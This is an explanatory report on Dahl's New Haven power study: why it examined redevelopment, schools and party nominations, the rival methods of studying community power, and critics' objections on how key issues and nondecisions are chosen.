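# Why the New Haven power study examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations

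## New Haven and the dispute over who runs a city

In the late 1950s Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale University, and two of his graduate students, Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, tried to establish who held power in Yale's home city of New Haven, Connecticut. They reconstructed public decisions on urban redevelopment, public education, and the political parties' nominations for office. Dahl called each of these fields an "issue-area". This report uses the shorter word "arena" for a field of public decisions that a researcher studies as a unit. In each arena they asked whose proposals went through and who blocked the others. They concluded that different people led in different arenas, and that no social or business elite ran the city.

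New Haven became the standard example for the pluralists, the scholars who held that different groups prevail in different arenas. Among other complaints, critics persistently suspected that Dahl would have reached a different answer if he had studied three other arenas. The wider controversy over power in American cities lasted a quarter of a century or longer, according to *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopedia article on the field. The choice of arenas mattered so much in that controversy because of what Dahl was arguing against and what he thought would count as proof.

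### Hunter's study of Atlanta

*Who Governs?*, Dahl's 1961 book on New Haven, opens with the old question of who actually governs when nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials are unequal. By the 1950s, many people accepted the answer that a social and economic elite runs things behind the elections. Robert and Helen Lynd had given that answer for Muncie, Indiana, in their two "Middletown" books of 1929 and 1937. Floyd Hunter gave it for Atlanta in *Community Power Structure* (1953), which made power the central subject of a community study, where earlier authors had treated it in passing.

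Hunter came to academic sociology after years of work for community agencies, and he studied power in Atlanta by asking people about it. He gathered lists of more than 175 prominent people, which a panel of fourteen judges who knew the city cut to forty. He then interviewed many of the forty about one another and about how the city got things done. The sociologist Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, describes Hunter's informants as upper-middle-class professionals and the allegedly powerful themselves. Businessmen dominated the final list, and Hunter concluded that a fairly small number of corporate leaders held power in Atlanta.

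Political scientists called this the reputational method, and they meant the name as a criticism. An informant can only report what he believes about power, and he may believe it because everyone else does. Asking informants to name the top leaders also assumes that the city has some. Three years after Hunter, the sociologist C. Wright Mills made a comparable case about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956), relying partly on evidence about who held the commanding posts in business, the military and government. This positional method has a different weakness, since a man may hold a high post and still lose important disputes.

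Domhoff, who sides with Hunter and has written at length against Dahl's account of New Haven, sorts the evidence by three questions: who holds positions of authority, whom informants consider powerful, and who wins when people propose or veto policies. The pluralists accepted only the third kind of evidence, but that does not make Hunter wrong about Atlanta. Later researchers returned to the city with both reputational and decisional evidence and, on Domhoff's reading, confirmed Hunter's findings. A study of Dallas found that all three kinds of evidence pointed the same way. The pluralists answered that Southern cities were unusual. That objection is compatible with Hunter's result for Atlanta and only limits how far it can be generalized. It seems fair, but the same caution ought to apply to generalizing from New Haven.

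### Dahl's test for a ruling elite

Before any New Haven results appeared in print, Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, set out what a believer in a ruling elite would have to show. He began with the popular conviction that "they" run things, whether "they" are the old families, the bankers, the City Hall machine or a party boss. He thought this view was appealing partly because it can be put in a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, the believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If an investigator finds the hidden leaders and they do not rule either, the believer can suggest another group behind them, and so on without end.

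Dahl wanted a version of the claim that could fail. By a ruling elite he meant a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when people disagree about key political issues, and whose success is not just a by-product of democratic rules. To test for one, a researcher has to do the following:

- define the supposed elite well enough that one can tell who belongs to it;
- find a fair sample of key political decisions on which the elite wants something different from what any other likely group wants;
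- check whether the elite regularly gets its way in those cases.

Researchers have to define the group before they see the results, or someone who believes in a ruling elite can keep swapping one hidden group for another. They also need cases of disagreement, because if the bankers and most of the voters want a new highway and the city builds it, nobody can tell whose wishes counted. And the elite has to win regularly, because almost any organized group wins sometimes.

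Dahl also warned against two shortcuts. The first is to treat the means of control as control itself, when a group with great wealth may be too divided or too uninterested to use it on city politics. The second is to assume that a group with power over one kind of decision has power over the rest. By these standards, he found it a "remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to test his main hypothesis against an array of specific cases. Domhoff, who quotes the remark, complains that it removed the substance of the dispute from discussion and made the argument look like one about method. The complaint has some merit, because Hunter had evidence of a kind and Dahl's standard ruled most of it out. But the standard is reasonable for the claim that a group rules, as opposed to the claim that it has extensive resources for ruling.

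The test leads to the decisional method, which identifies who has power by reconstructing actual decisions. The researcher picks some arenas, lists the decisions taken in each, and uses documents and interviews to work out who made proposals, who opposed them and what happened. He attributes power to the people who got a proposal through or stopped one, then compares the names across arenas. *Democracy's Power Structure*, an early review of *Who Governs?*, describes the core of the research similarly, as an effort to identify everyone involved in making decisions in the three arenas.

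### Why the choice of decisions matters so much

Hunter could ask about power in general and let his informants decide which matters to consider and how much weight to give each. The decisional method requires researchers to select a set of decisions first, because they can observe who wins and loses only on particular issues.

The disputes a researcher chooses to study can determine the conclusion, as an invented case shows. Suppose that over ten years a city has twelve serious disputes between its merchants and other groups: four about property taxes, four about schools and four about party nominations. The merchants win all four tax disputes, one school dispute and no nomination disputes. They have won five of the twelve, which is a sign of some influence but not of control. Even if they judged every decision correctly, a researcher who studied only taxes would conclude that the merchants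 ruled the city, and one who studied only nominations would conclude that the merchants had no influence.

This can be put a little more generally. Let *w* be the share of disputes that a group wins in a given arena, and let *s* be that arena's share of the researcher's sample. With three arenas, the group's overall rate of success is

*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + *s*₃*w*₃.

The city's politics determine each *w*, but the researcher chooses each *s*, and an arena that he leaves out has an *s* of zero, however much the group dominates it. The total therefore depends on both the city and the study, and their effects can be separated only if there is some independent reason for the weights. In Dahl's test, that reason has to come from the requirement that the cases be a "fair sample" of "key" decisions, but scholars have never agreed on what makes a decision key.

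Dahl based his own conclusion mostly on whether the same people led in each arena, rather than on a single total of this sort. The choice of arenas affects this comparison too, because specialized leadership is easier to find in some sets of arenas than in others. Three arenas that all bear directly on the tax bill might well have the same merchants as leaders, while arenas with separate memberships, procedures and sources of money are likely to have different ones.

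The burden of proof is also uneven. Someone who claims that an elite rules a city has to show that it generally wins on key decisions, while a critic needs to find only one key arena where it regularly loses. This is a proper way to test a sweeping claim, and it means that a study of three arenas can in principle refute such a claim but not establish one. The refutation holds only if the arena was a key one and the elite wanted to win there.

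### The city and the researchers

New Haven in the 1950s had about 160,000 people, several old manufacturing firms, and Yale. Dahl's *Who Governs?* describes it as a democratic community in the everyday sense. Most adults could vote, a fairly high proportion did, and two parties ran rival candidates in elections that were honest apart from some tampering with absentee ballots. Richard Lee, a Democrat, was elected mayor in 1953 and served until the end of 1969, so the research took place early in a long and energetic administration.

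Wealth in New Haven was also concentrated enough that, if it routinely led to political control, the effect should have been visible. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one-sixteenth of one percent of the taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. Most were corporations, and an electricity company ranked first at $22 million. Yale ranked only tenth, because much of its property was exempt from tax. The median family income in 1949 was about $2,700. More than one family in five had less than $1,000, and one in forty had $10,000 or more.

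Each of the three researchers wrote a book based on the project. Dahl's *Who Governs?* is the general account and covers the period from the patrician families who governed the town before 1840 to Mayor Lee. Dahl announced Polsby's *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) as a companion volume. It is largely a critique of earlier community studies, including Hunter's, and argues that their evidence often failed to support their conclusions. Wolfinger's *The Politics of Progress* (1974) covers Lee's government and its redevelopment program. Wolfinger had watched the mayor and his chief lieutenants at work, so some of what the study reports about Lee's motives comes from direct observation rather than later interviews.

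Dahl's test required a well-defined elite, so he drew up two lists. The Social Notables were the city's high society, identified from the invitation lists for an annual society ball. The Economic Notables were its business and property elite, people who headed large firms, banks or utilities, sat on several important boards, or owned a great deal of taxable property. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), an article defending the New Haven work, Wolfinger gives the totals as 231 Social Notables and 238 Economic Notables. Only 24 people, about a tenth of either list, were on both, and he cited this against critics who treated the two groups as one. About a third of the Notables lived in New Haven itself. Wolfinger thought the others could still have a stake in its politics, since men qualified as Economic Notables through their control of property in the city.

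Dahl also needed a way to measure who prevailed. In *Who Governs?*, people have direct influence when they successfully initiate or veto policy proposals. Dahl distinguished this from indirect influence, which most voters have to a moderate degree because elected leaders consider what voters will accept. Leaders have a great deal of indirect influence over one another for the same reason. He admitted that he could not measure indirect influence precisely, and that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as respond to them, an ambiguity he thought probably impossible to resolve with the evidence then available. Most critics attacked the count of successful proposals and vetoes. As Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, it was only one of six working measures of influence in the book, and the other five have received oddly little attention. Still, it is the measure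 most directly relevant to who led in each arena.

Dahl considered five possible patterns of leadership in a city. Economic Notables might coordinate everything in private. An elected executive might hold together a "grand coalition of coalitions", or a set of chieftains might bargain on more equal terms until they agreed. The last two patterns had no general coordination, and the leaders of each arena would either stay within it or fight the leaders of other arenas.

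Dahl mainly found that leadership differed by arena, that few leaders were Notables of either kind, and that under Lee the mayor linked people who were otherwise separate. He called this an executive-centered coalition. Before 1953 the arenas had run more or less independently, each with its own leaders, and chieftains bargained with one another briefly before Lee's coalition took shape. Relations between the two political parties followed a different pattern of constant rivalry. Only a few people had much direct influence at any time, so Dahl did not claim that the citizens of New Haven governed themselves in any strict sense. He rejected the idea that the Economic Notables ruled covertly, although he allowed that they influenced certain important decisions.

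Dahl rejected the idea that a secret group controlled New Haven, relying partly on the reconstructed decisions and partly on interviews that he and his colleagues held with fifty prominent citizens, none of whom hinted at such a group. He observed that scholars and newspapermen seemed to have little trouble uncovering such groups elsewhere, so it was unlikely that New Haven's was so much better hidden. This is a decent argument against a conspiracy that managed the decisions in question. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the city's affairs, because the fifty had been extensively involved in the kinds of decisions the researchers were asking about. If the Notables exercised their power mainly in other areas, the people interviewed might not have known.

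## The case for the three arenas

The pluralists argued that a group with general influence over New Haven's officials would have used it on party nominations, redevelopment and the schools, because so much public money, land and authority was at stake there. This was their answer to the suspicion that the Notables exercised their power in other parts of the city's affairs. Dahl gave a reason for studying each arena and another for studying the three together. Polsby later proposed general criteria for deciding which issues to study.

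### Dahl's reasons for each arena

Dahl chose party nominations because they determine who will hold public office. He chose redevelopment because New Haven's program was the largest in the country by past and planned spending, and public education because it was important in itself and the most expensive item in the city's budget. Other material from the New Haven project strengthens all three reasons.

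One question guiding *Who Governs?* was how much the right to vote matters when citizens are so unequal in wealth and status. An elite that controlled both parties' nominations could have limited voters to two candidates it found acceptable, without needing to interfere with the vote count. The study could not have ruled this out without examining nominations.

The city's history gives another reason to study nominations. In Dahl's account, the patricians who governed before 1840 had the most wealth, the best education, the highest social standing and the main offices. Industrialists later took over the wealth and the leading positions in public life. They were followed by politicians from immigrant, working-class families, whom Dahl called the "ex-plebes". These politicians had modest social standing but were popular with voters, who elected them to offices that came with legal authority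 and city jobs to hand out. People without wealth had therefore gained power in New Haven partly through nominations, which made nominations an obvious place to look for a counterweight to the Notables.

Still, Dahl slightly overstates his reason. Domhoff notes in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that Dahl thought the city offered analogies with national politics because it had a "highly competitive two-party system". Where either party can win, a nomination decides who becomes one of the two serious candidates, and the voters choose between them. A nomination settles who will hold office only where one party always wins.

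Redevelopment is the easiest of the three arenas to defend. Under the federal urban renewal program, which began in 1949, a city bought land in districts it considered run-down, cleared it, and passed it on to developers or public bodies for new uses. Federal grants generally covered two-thirds of the net cost. Dahl's claim that New Haven had the largest program makes most sense as a measure of spending per resident, since a city of its size could hardly outspend New York or Chicago in total.

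A later figure from Wolfinger supports the claim in this form. In 1966, New Haven's program, measured by federal grants, came to $790.25 per head, nearly fifteen times the mean of $53.51 for all cities. If the federal share was the usual two-thirds, the total net cost was about $1,185 per head, of which the city and, in some cases, the state paid about $395.

New Haven was also $736.74 above the mean. This was more than eight standard deviations, a measure of how far cities typically lie from the average, so the standard deviation must have been less than about $92. Renewal money was very unevenly distributed, so a gap this large was far less improbable than it would be for people's heights, where the odds would be one in trillions. According to Wolfinger, 29 percent of cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people had no project in the execution phase at the end of 1963. He took this as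 a sign that such projects were hard to carry out, which makes it more notable that a mayor could manage several.

The 1966 figure dates from several years after the research, so it cannot have been Dahl's reason for choosing the arena. But it confirms that he was right about the scale of the city's redevelopment. It is harder to generalize from New Haven, though, because most other cities did not have redevelopment on that scale.

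Dahl also had a theoretical reason for including redevelopment. He wanted to know whether patterns of influence were durable or changing, and *Who Governs?* asks what had happened to popular control and leadership as the city took on a "gigantic program of urban reconstruction". He had to study the program to answer that question.

The schools took between a quarter and a third of city spending, so large property owners had a stake in them even if their own children went elsewhere. The fifty largest owners held a third of the city's assessed real estate. At a uniform tax rate, they would have paid nearly 33 cents of every extra dollar of property tax raised for schools. Critics replied that the Notables took little interest in schools or nominations. Still, the tax burden would have given a ruling group with large holdings in the city a reason to want some control over the school budget.

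### Why the arenas had to differ

More ambitiously, Dahl thought it reasonable to expect that the Notables' participation in the three arenas, taken together, would reveal how much influence they had over public officials, relative to other people. In his appendix on methods, he explained that he had picked arenas he expected to cut across a wide variety of interests and participants.

Dahl needed different arenas because he was asking whether the same people make different kinds of decisions, and one arena can't answer that. The pluralists thought Hunter's reputational method ignored this question. In *Who Rules in Local Communities*, a survey of the controversy, Rice (1982) reports Wolfinger's complaint that the method treats a leader's power as equal on all issues. An informant who names the most powerful man in town may be thinking of the last bond issue, and that man may have no say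 over who becomes a school principal.

Dahl's account of political resources shows how the comparison was supposed to work. He defined resources as whatever people can use to influence others, including money, social standing, knowledge, public office and popularity. Under the patricians these were cumulative, so a man far ahead in wealth was usually far ahead in nearly everything else. By the 1950s, Dahl argued, inequalities remained but were dispersed, and people with a great deal of one resource often had little of another.

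Leadership in each arena depends on different resources. Popularity and a following among party workers are especially useful in getting a nomination. Redevelopment calls for capital, land, technical skill and good relations with Washington, while professional standing and the support of teachers and parents count for more in the schools. If resources are cumulative, the same people should be able to lead in all three arenas despite these differences. If resources are dispersed, the leaders should be different people. Three arenas that all depended on access to capital would have been a poor test, because people with capital would probably have led in all of them under either theory.

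The pluralists could also present their selection as a correction to earlier research. Rice quotes a summary by L. Vaughn Blankenship, who had compared the two methods in two small communities in New York State. Blankenship wrote that, in the pluralists' view, some researchers had found elites because they talked mostly to businessmen or looked only at activities that were traditionally "of great concern to the social and economic elite". Researchers who study a city's charity drives and downtown improvement plans will naturally find influential bankers. By adding schools and nominations, the pluralists could find out whether the bankers' influence extended further.

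This is a good argument against studying business matters alone. However, finding different leaders in each arena does not by itself show that no elite rules. A ruling group might divide the work, with its bankers handling redevelopment and its lawyers handling the parties. Dahl therefore also asked which strata of the community the leaders came from and whether they acted together. His lists of Notables were essential because they let him check whether different leaders belonged to the same social or business elite. His conclusion rests on both specialized leadership and the scarcity of Notables among the leaders, since specialization alone would have been much weaker evidence.

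The claim that the arenas would reveal the Notables' relative influence also depends on the assumption that people who can generally get their way with officials will tend to do so where the money and offices are. That seems plausible for a group that governs a city in any ordinary sense. It is less plausible for a group that cares intensely about a few matters and leaves the rest alone. Such a group might still be powerful, but it would not be a ruling elite, which is the idea Dahl was testing.

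### The decisions that the researchers reconstructed

After choosing the arenas, the researchers still had to decide which decisions to study, because each arena contained hundreds. Rice reports that another political scientist, William Schultze, divided Dahl's procedure into selecting the key issues, identifying the stages through which each was resolved, and observing what people did at each stage. The stages matter because the person who announces a policy is often not the one who thought of it. For a school building, the researchers would want to know who suggested it, who objected, who changed the plan, and who had the authority to approve the money.

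For redevelopment, Dahl listed eight decisions or groups of decisions from 1950 to 1958:

- creating the city's Redevelopment Agency;
- building and extending the Oak Street Connector, a highway into downtown;
- redeveloping the Oak Street district;
- setting up the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents that Mayor Lee used to build support for the program;
- redeveloping the Church Street area downtown;
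- redeveloping the Wooster Square neighborhood;
- developing the Long Wharf area;
- settling a dispute with a jeweler named Savitt over the price of his property.

For public education he listed another eight, from 1953 to 1959. The largest was the sale of the city's old high schools to Yale and the construction of two new ones. The others concerned school budgets, the promotion procedure, major appointments, a plan to set salaries by ratios, library funds, a proposal on juvenile delinquency, and an eye-testing program.

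The nominations seem to go back much further, covering the parties' choices of candidates for mayor from 1941 to 1957. That would include nine elections, since New Haven elected its mayors every two years. *Democracy's Power Structure* gives the period 1955 to 1959 for all three arenas, but the dates given for the decisions themselves span a much longer period.

The researchers could compare leadership before and after Lee took office in redevelopment and nominations, because the redevelopment list begins under his predecessor and the nominations probably begin long before him. The eight school decisions begin in the year of his election, so they provide little basis for the same comparison.

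The decisions on the lists also vary greatly in scale. Clearing and rebuilding part of downtown was an enormous undertaking, whereas the bargaining over one jeweler's property was a small episode, though perhaps a revealing one, because the owner was openly resisting the city. In the schools, the sale of the old buildings to Yale and the eye tests each count as one decision. Unless Dahl gave larger matters more weight when he counted successes, a minor win would count as much as a major one. This is not a serious problem if the same people tended to win on large and small matters alike, but otherwise the totals could mislead in either direction.

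### Polsby's importance criteria

Dahl justified his arenas by their cost and by the power of public office. Polsby tried to generalize this reasoning in his 1963 book. The book appeared after the team had finished its fieldwork, so its criteria are best understood as a statement of the principles behind the choice and cannot be a rule the team had published in advance.

Polsby had a particular reason for wanting explicit criteria. As Rice explains, he suspected that Hunter's informants answered with the most conspicuous issues in mind and overlooked others that had affected the whole community. A researcher who picks whatever has been in the newspapers can make the same mistake. Polsby therefore proposed to judge issues by the consequences of their outcomes, using four criteria:

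- how many people the outcomes affect;
- how many different kinds of community resources they distribute;
- how large an amount of resources they distribute;
- how drastically they alter the existing distribution.

This is essentially the usual wording. Rice prints the first item as "How are people affected by outcomes", but the word "many" is almost certainly missing. The other items all concern a number, amount or degree, and a criterion about how people are affected would cover all of them.

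All three arenas affect many people. Schools matter to pupils, parents, staff and taxpayers, who numbered more than 80,000, judging by Dahl's property figures. Nominations limit every voter's choice. Redevelopment most severely affected the smaller number of people whose homes and shops stood in the districts to be cleared, but its costs and its effects on downtown extended to the rest of the city. This criterion alone rules out few policy areas, because nearly any citywide policy affects most residents in some way.

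Redevelopment decisions distributed an especially wide range of resources, including land, housing, business sites, construction contracts, federal grants and future tax revenue. School decisions distributed jobs, promotions, buildings and contracts, as well as education itself. A nomination directly distributes only a chance at office. But if the candidate wins, office brings legal authority, appointments and influence over spending, which is why Dahl treated it as a source of other resources. Whether to count those as products of the nomination is a matter of judgment.

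The amounts are clearest for schools and redevelopment, which have budgets. Schools were a large item in New Haven's spending, accounting for a quarter to a third of the total year after year. The renewal figure of $790.25 per head is large compared with other cities, but it measures federal grants for a whole set of projects, so it cannot be compared directly with an annual school budget. Nominations have no comparable figure. Counting all the money that the winning candidate later controls would include the school and redevelopment budgets, so a total for the three arenas would count the same dollars twice.

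Redevelopment also altered the existing distribution more than anything else on the lists. It took land from some owners and residents and made it available to others, and it changed how the center of the city was used. School budgets mostly paid for the same buildings and largely the same staff each year, so they could be very expensive yet redistribute little in any given year. The sale of the high schools was an exception. Nominations varied even more. Little changed when a party renominated a sitting mayor, but the Democrats' choice of Lee eventually put in office a mayor who rebuilt much of downtown.

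Redevelopment therefore qualifies on every criterion. The schools qualify mainly because of the number of people and the amount of money involved. The argument for nominations is the indirect one that choosing officials affects everything they do. That argument is sound, but it would also justify studying appointments to city boards, or any other procedure for selecting people with authority.

The criteria give good grounds for saying that all three arenas were important, but they do not establish that these were the three most important arenas in New Haven. That would require assessing taxation, policing, public health and the rest in the same way. Wolfinger acknowledged that neither Polsby nor Andrew McFarland, who later suggested four more criteria, said how high an issue must score to count as important. Because Polsby framed his criteria in terms of outcomes, they apply most naturally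 to individual decisions. The size of the whole school budget is a reason to study the budget, but it does not make an eye-testing program a key issue.

### Redevelopment as a favorable test for the elite thesis

Redevelopment is the best reply to a critic who accepts that the arenas were important but suspects that the pluralists picked ones in which businessmen were unlikely to appear. If a business elite ran New Haven, it is hard to think of a public program it would have had more reason to control.

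Dahl's definition of the Economic Notables strengthens the point. According to Domhoff, a corporation's president or chairman qualified if its property was among the fifty highest assessments in the city in any year from 1953 to 1957, and an individual owner qualified with property assessed at $250,000 or more. Every director of a New Haven bank also qualified. Assessments averaged 49.2 percent of the sale price for property sold in 1957, so the $250,000 threshold corresponded to a market value of about half a million dollars. Such owners and executives had a direct interest in which land the city took, which streets it built and where the new shops and offices went, and banks had a further interest as lenders.

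The argument resembles a familiar one about evidence in general. A failed prediction counts most against a theory when the theory made the prediction with great confidence. Let *E* be the hypothesis that the Notables run the city, and let *A* be the finding that they seldom lead in a particular arena. The effect of the finding is then

odds on *E* afterward = odds on *E* before × P(*A* | *E*) / P(*A* | not *E*),

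where P(*A* | *E*) is the probability of the finding if the Notables do run the city, and P(*A* | not *E*) is its probability if they do not.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the Notables do or do not run the city. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they would seldom lead in redevelopment if they ran the city, and a 50 percent chance if they did not. If he learns that they seldom led, he should multiply his even odds by 0.1/0.5, which lowers the probability that they run the city to about 17 percent. For nominations, the corresponding chances might be 60 and 90 percent, because even a ruling elite might leave the routine work of the parties to others. Starting again from even odds, the same finding there would lower the probability only to 40 percent.

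On these assumptions, redevelopment provides far stronger evidence against a ruling elite than nominations do. The pluralists also appear to have been generous to the elite thesis, since they included the arena where it was most likely to hold. A finding that businessmen led redevelopment would have supported the thesis less strongly than the opposite finding counts against it, because businessmen might well lead on downtown property in a city they did not otherwise control.

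The weak point is the 10 percent figure, which rests on the assumption that a ruling elite would lead openly in redevelopment, by making proposals or defeating them. An elite that could rely on a sympathetic mayor to do what it wanted might have no need to. If the observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a ruling elite would behave in this way, the same finding lowers his probability only from 50 to about 44 percent. So the argument succeeds only if the researchers would have noticed business control in the form it was most likely to take.

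They reported that Mayor Lee and his aides developed new programs and then sold them to business, Yale and the public. Wolfinger insisted that a mass of evidence supported this conclusion. Critics had focused on one part of it, that the Citizens Action Commission never opposed Lee's proposals, as if Dahl had relied on that alone to show that business did not dominate renewal.

Domhoff later examined the transcripts of the original interviews, which Dahl shared with him, and found some evidence pointing the other way. Harold Grabino, who worked for the Redevelopment Agency, had told an interviewer that nothing happened in New Haven without the approval of the First New Haven National Bank. The interviewer noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. The pluralists distrusted such general remarks about who is powerful, with some reason. But Grabino also gave a specific example. In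 one project the city generally planned to lease the land, but the bank wanted to own its site and was going to get it. The bank was getting its way on a particular decision, though that decision concerned the terms of one transaction within a program that others had designed.

Domhoff also found archival evidence that a Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government for renewal funds and that the Chamber of Commerce fully supported the local program. The lobbying is the more damaging finding, because redevelopment depended largely on obtaining federal money. The Chamber's support fits either account, since businessmen would presumably have welcomed the program whether they had devised it or Lee had persuaded them.

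Domhoff also objects to the list of Economic Notables, which he calls a "grab bag" of large firms, small firms and individual owners. He instead traced which firms shared directors, and found that 54 of the 60 New Haven businesses with at least $1 million in assets in 1959 belonged to a single network, with the First New Haven National Bank at its center. This may be a better picture of how business was organized, but it does little to undermine the redevelopment test. Dahl's list included every director of a New Haven bank, so the men at the center of Domhoff's network were already on it. A broad list also made it easier to find Notables among the leaders.

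Domhoff, the most persistent critic of the New Haven study, directed most of his effort at redevelopment. He considered the arena relevant, and his main complaint is that Dahl misread what happened there. Even Dahl did not dismiss business as fully as the word "absence" suggests. According to Domhoff's summary, Dahl thought that downtown businessmen seldom started anything but could often block proposals that directly threatened their economic interests. Since vetoes also counted as direct influence, the evidence from redevelopment is much stronger against the idea that business directed the program than against the idea that the mayor had to stay within limits that business would accept.

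## Whether there is an objective test of an important issue

Dahl and Polsby had shown that large sums of money, land and public offices were at stake in the three arenas. But Dahl's test for a ruling elite required "key" decisions, and the pluralists and their critics first disagreed over what makes a decision key. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that the pluralists had no objective way to tell important issues from unimportant ones. By a count that Baldwin cites, it was the most cited article that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

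Bachrach and Baratz thought that the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter were sound, but that the pluralists had also adopted assumptions that predetermined their conclusions.

### The missing definition

Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that Dahl never defines "key decision" in *Who Governs?*. He gives reasons for choosing the three arenas but no general rule for judging an arena's importance, so nobody can check whether those he left out, such as policing or property taxes, were less important.

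In his 1958 article, Dahl had required that two or more groups actually disagree about a key issue. Bachrach and Baratz replied that groups also disagree about trivial things. Two neighborhood clubs, for example, might fight for months over the name of a park. A researcher who relied on disagreement alone would find "key" issues in practically any town, and because different groups would probably win different ones, he would tend to conclude that power was widely spread.

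This criticism is a little unfair to Dahl, who had called disagreement a necessary condition and allowed that it might not be sufficient. His definition was incomplete rather than wrong. Still, the gap matters because his whole test depends on a fair sample of key decisions.

Dahl also seems to have relaxed the condition when he measured influence in New Haven. Wolfinger (1971), in *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, recalls that Dahl used three signs of power "of roughly the same strength", and that one of them was getting a proposal adopted without opposition. Wolfinger mentions this to show that the pluralists did not look only at open conflict. But it means an uncontested success could raise a leader's score in 1961, although by Dahl's 1958 standard it could not have tested whether an elite ruled.

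Polsby's early position was easier to attack. In a 1960 article he had proposed that researchers study issues "generally agreed to be significant". Bachrach and Baratz objected that he did not explain how to find out what people generally agreed on, or how far to trust the agreement. He was relying on reputation to identify important issues, much as Hunter had relied on it to identify powerful people. Polsby also assumed that every community has significant issues out in the open, just as Hunter had assumed in his questions that Atlanta had top leaders.

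The comparison with Hunter only partly works. Residents know what matters to them better than they know who persuaded the mayor in private, so their opinions are better evidence about importance than about power. But when a researcher asks people about significant issues, they are likely to think first of conspicuous ones, as Polsby himself complained of Hunter's informants.

### Issues that never arise

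Bachrach and Baratz's deeper reason for distrusting any list of public issues was their view that people exercise power by keeping disputes from starting as well as by winning them. Preventing disputes was the second "face" in their title. They gave the example of a professor who decides in his office to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then sits through the meeting in silence, so that the minutes would record no dispute or winner. He may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, expect to be in a minority of one, or believe that the institution's procedures would bury his proposal.

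In later work they called this a nondecision, meaning that a grievance or proposal is kept from ever becoming a public issue. Nondecisions make it harder to choose what to study. A researcher draws his cases from a sampling frame, which here is the full list of decisions. If he picks badly from a complete list, he can pick again, perhaps at random, but if powerful people have influenced what got onto the list, no method of picking from it will help, because the missing cases are the ones in which those people were most successful.

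Dahl conceded in 1958 that an elite might shape opinion so thoroughly that the community would only appear to agree with it, but he thought that confirming such a claim would still require a set of concrete decisions. Bachrach and Baratz took this as proof that he had missed the point. But the New Haven book is less naive than its critics suggest. In *Comment* (1971), Frederick Frey responded to Wolfinger while trying to stay out of the quarrel, and found the book "replete with trenchant insights" into nonissues, political myths and the rules of the game. Dahl discussed these influences in his narrative but did not use them to choose his cases.

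### What Polsby's criteria can and cannot rank

Polsby's 1963 criteria answer part of the complaint by replacing a vague appeal to general agreement with questions about how many people an outcome affects and how much it distributes or redistributes. A researcher can look up a school budget or count the households in a clearance area, and another researcher can repeat the work to check the figures. Frey believed that Polsby's discussion was the first explicit treatment of the problem.

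A researcher can use the criteria to rank two issues without further judgment only when one issue comes out ahead on every criterion. Neither redevelopment nor the schools did. The schools probably affected more people in New Haven in a given year, while redevelopment did more to change how resources were distributed. To rank one above the other, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and Polsby supplied no weights.

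McFarland's four additional criteria, from *Power and Leadership in Pluralist Systems* (1969), may give a fuller picture of an issue, but they make it harder to put issues in order. Suppose that an issue's score on one criterion is unrelated to its score on any other, and that there are no ties. The probability that one of two issues is ahead on all *k* criteria is then

2 × (1/2)^*k*.

This comes to one pair in eight with Polsby's four criteria, and one pair in 128 with eight criteria. The real figures would be higher, because an issue that involves a lot of money usually affects a lot of people. But adding a criterion can't rank two issues that the existing criteria leave unranked, unless somebody decides how to weigh the criteria.

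Even with a complete ranking of issues by importance, the lack of a threshold for key issues, which Wolfinger acknowledged, could change a study's result. Suppose a city's merchants won the three most important of ten disputes and lost the rest. They would look like a ruling elite if only those three counted as key, but like one interest among several if all ten counted, since they would have won only 30 percent. Dahl's lists mixed very large and very small decisions, so the choice of threshold could have affected the New Haven results too.

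A researcher could set an arbitrary threshold, such as including every decision that involved at least 1 percent of the city's annual spending. If he announced it before seeing who won, he could not move it to suit his conclusion. Geoffrey Debnam (1975) took roughly this view in *Nondecisions and Power*, where he argued that an observer can fix the required level of significance only by stating criteria within a particular study. That seems right, and it suggests that the pluralists needed a rule published in advance more than they needed the correct rule, but Polsby's list came too late to provide one for New Haven.

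### Challenges to the dominant values

Bachrach and Baratz offered a different test. They wanted researchers to begin by studying the "mobilization of bias", the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase for the way a community's values, myths and procedures favor some groups over others. An issue would be important if it challenged the predominant values or the established rules of the game, and unimportant otherwise. They admitted that such judgments could not be entirely objective, but thought that a researcher who avoided them would have no sound basis for separating key decisions from routine ones.

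This test identifies issues that Polsby's criteria can miss. A city may argue every year about a school budget of several million dollars without anyone questioning who ought to pay. A proposal to tax Yale's exempt property might involve less money, but it would challenge a settled rule about who pays, and how it failed could reveal more about power than ten years of budget disputes.

The test is hard to apply, though, because a city has more than one dominant value. Redevelopment in New Haven involved taking private land against some owners' wishes, which conflicts with property rights. It also promised new business and a revived downtown, which would have pleased nearly everyone who valued growth. So whether the city's largest program counted as an important issue depends on which value the researcher treats as dominant. The jeweler Savitt's dispute over his property might qualify more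 easily than the program as a whole. And if the program did not qualify, redevelopment would count as unimportant even though families lost their homes to it.

The more serious worry is that a believer in a ruling elite could use the test to dismiss any evidence that no such elite exists. If the elite wins a dispute, he can say the dispute threatened its position and the victory shows its power. If it loses, he can say the dispute cannot have been a real challenge, since the elite would otherwise have stopped it. Jan Deutsch, a legal scholar who took up the idea in 1968, came close to this reasoning. In a passage Wolfinger quotes, Deutsch argued that if an elite exists, the agenda presumably favors it, and it will then be "largely indifferent to the outcomes of community decisions", which would mean that no number of lost decisions could be evidence against its existence.

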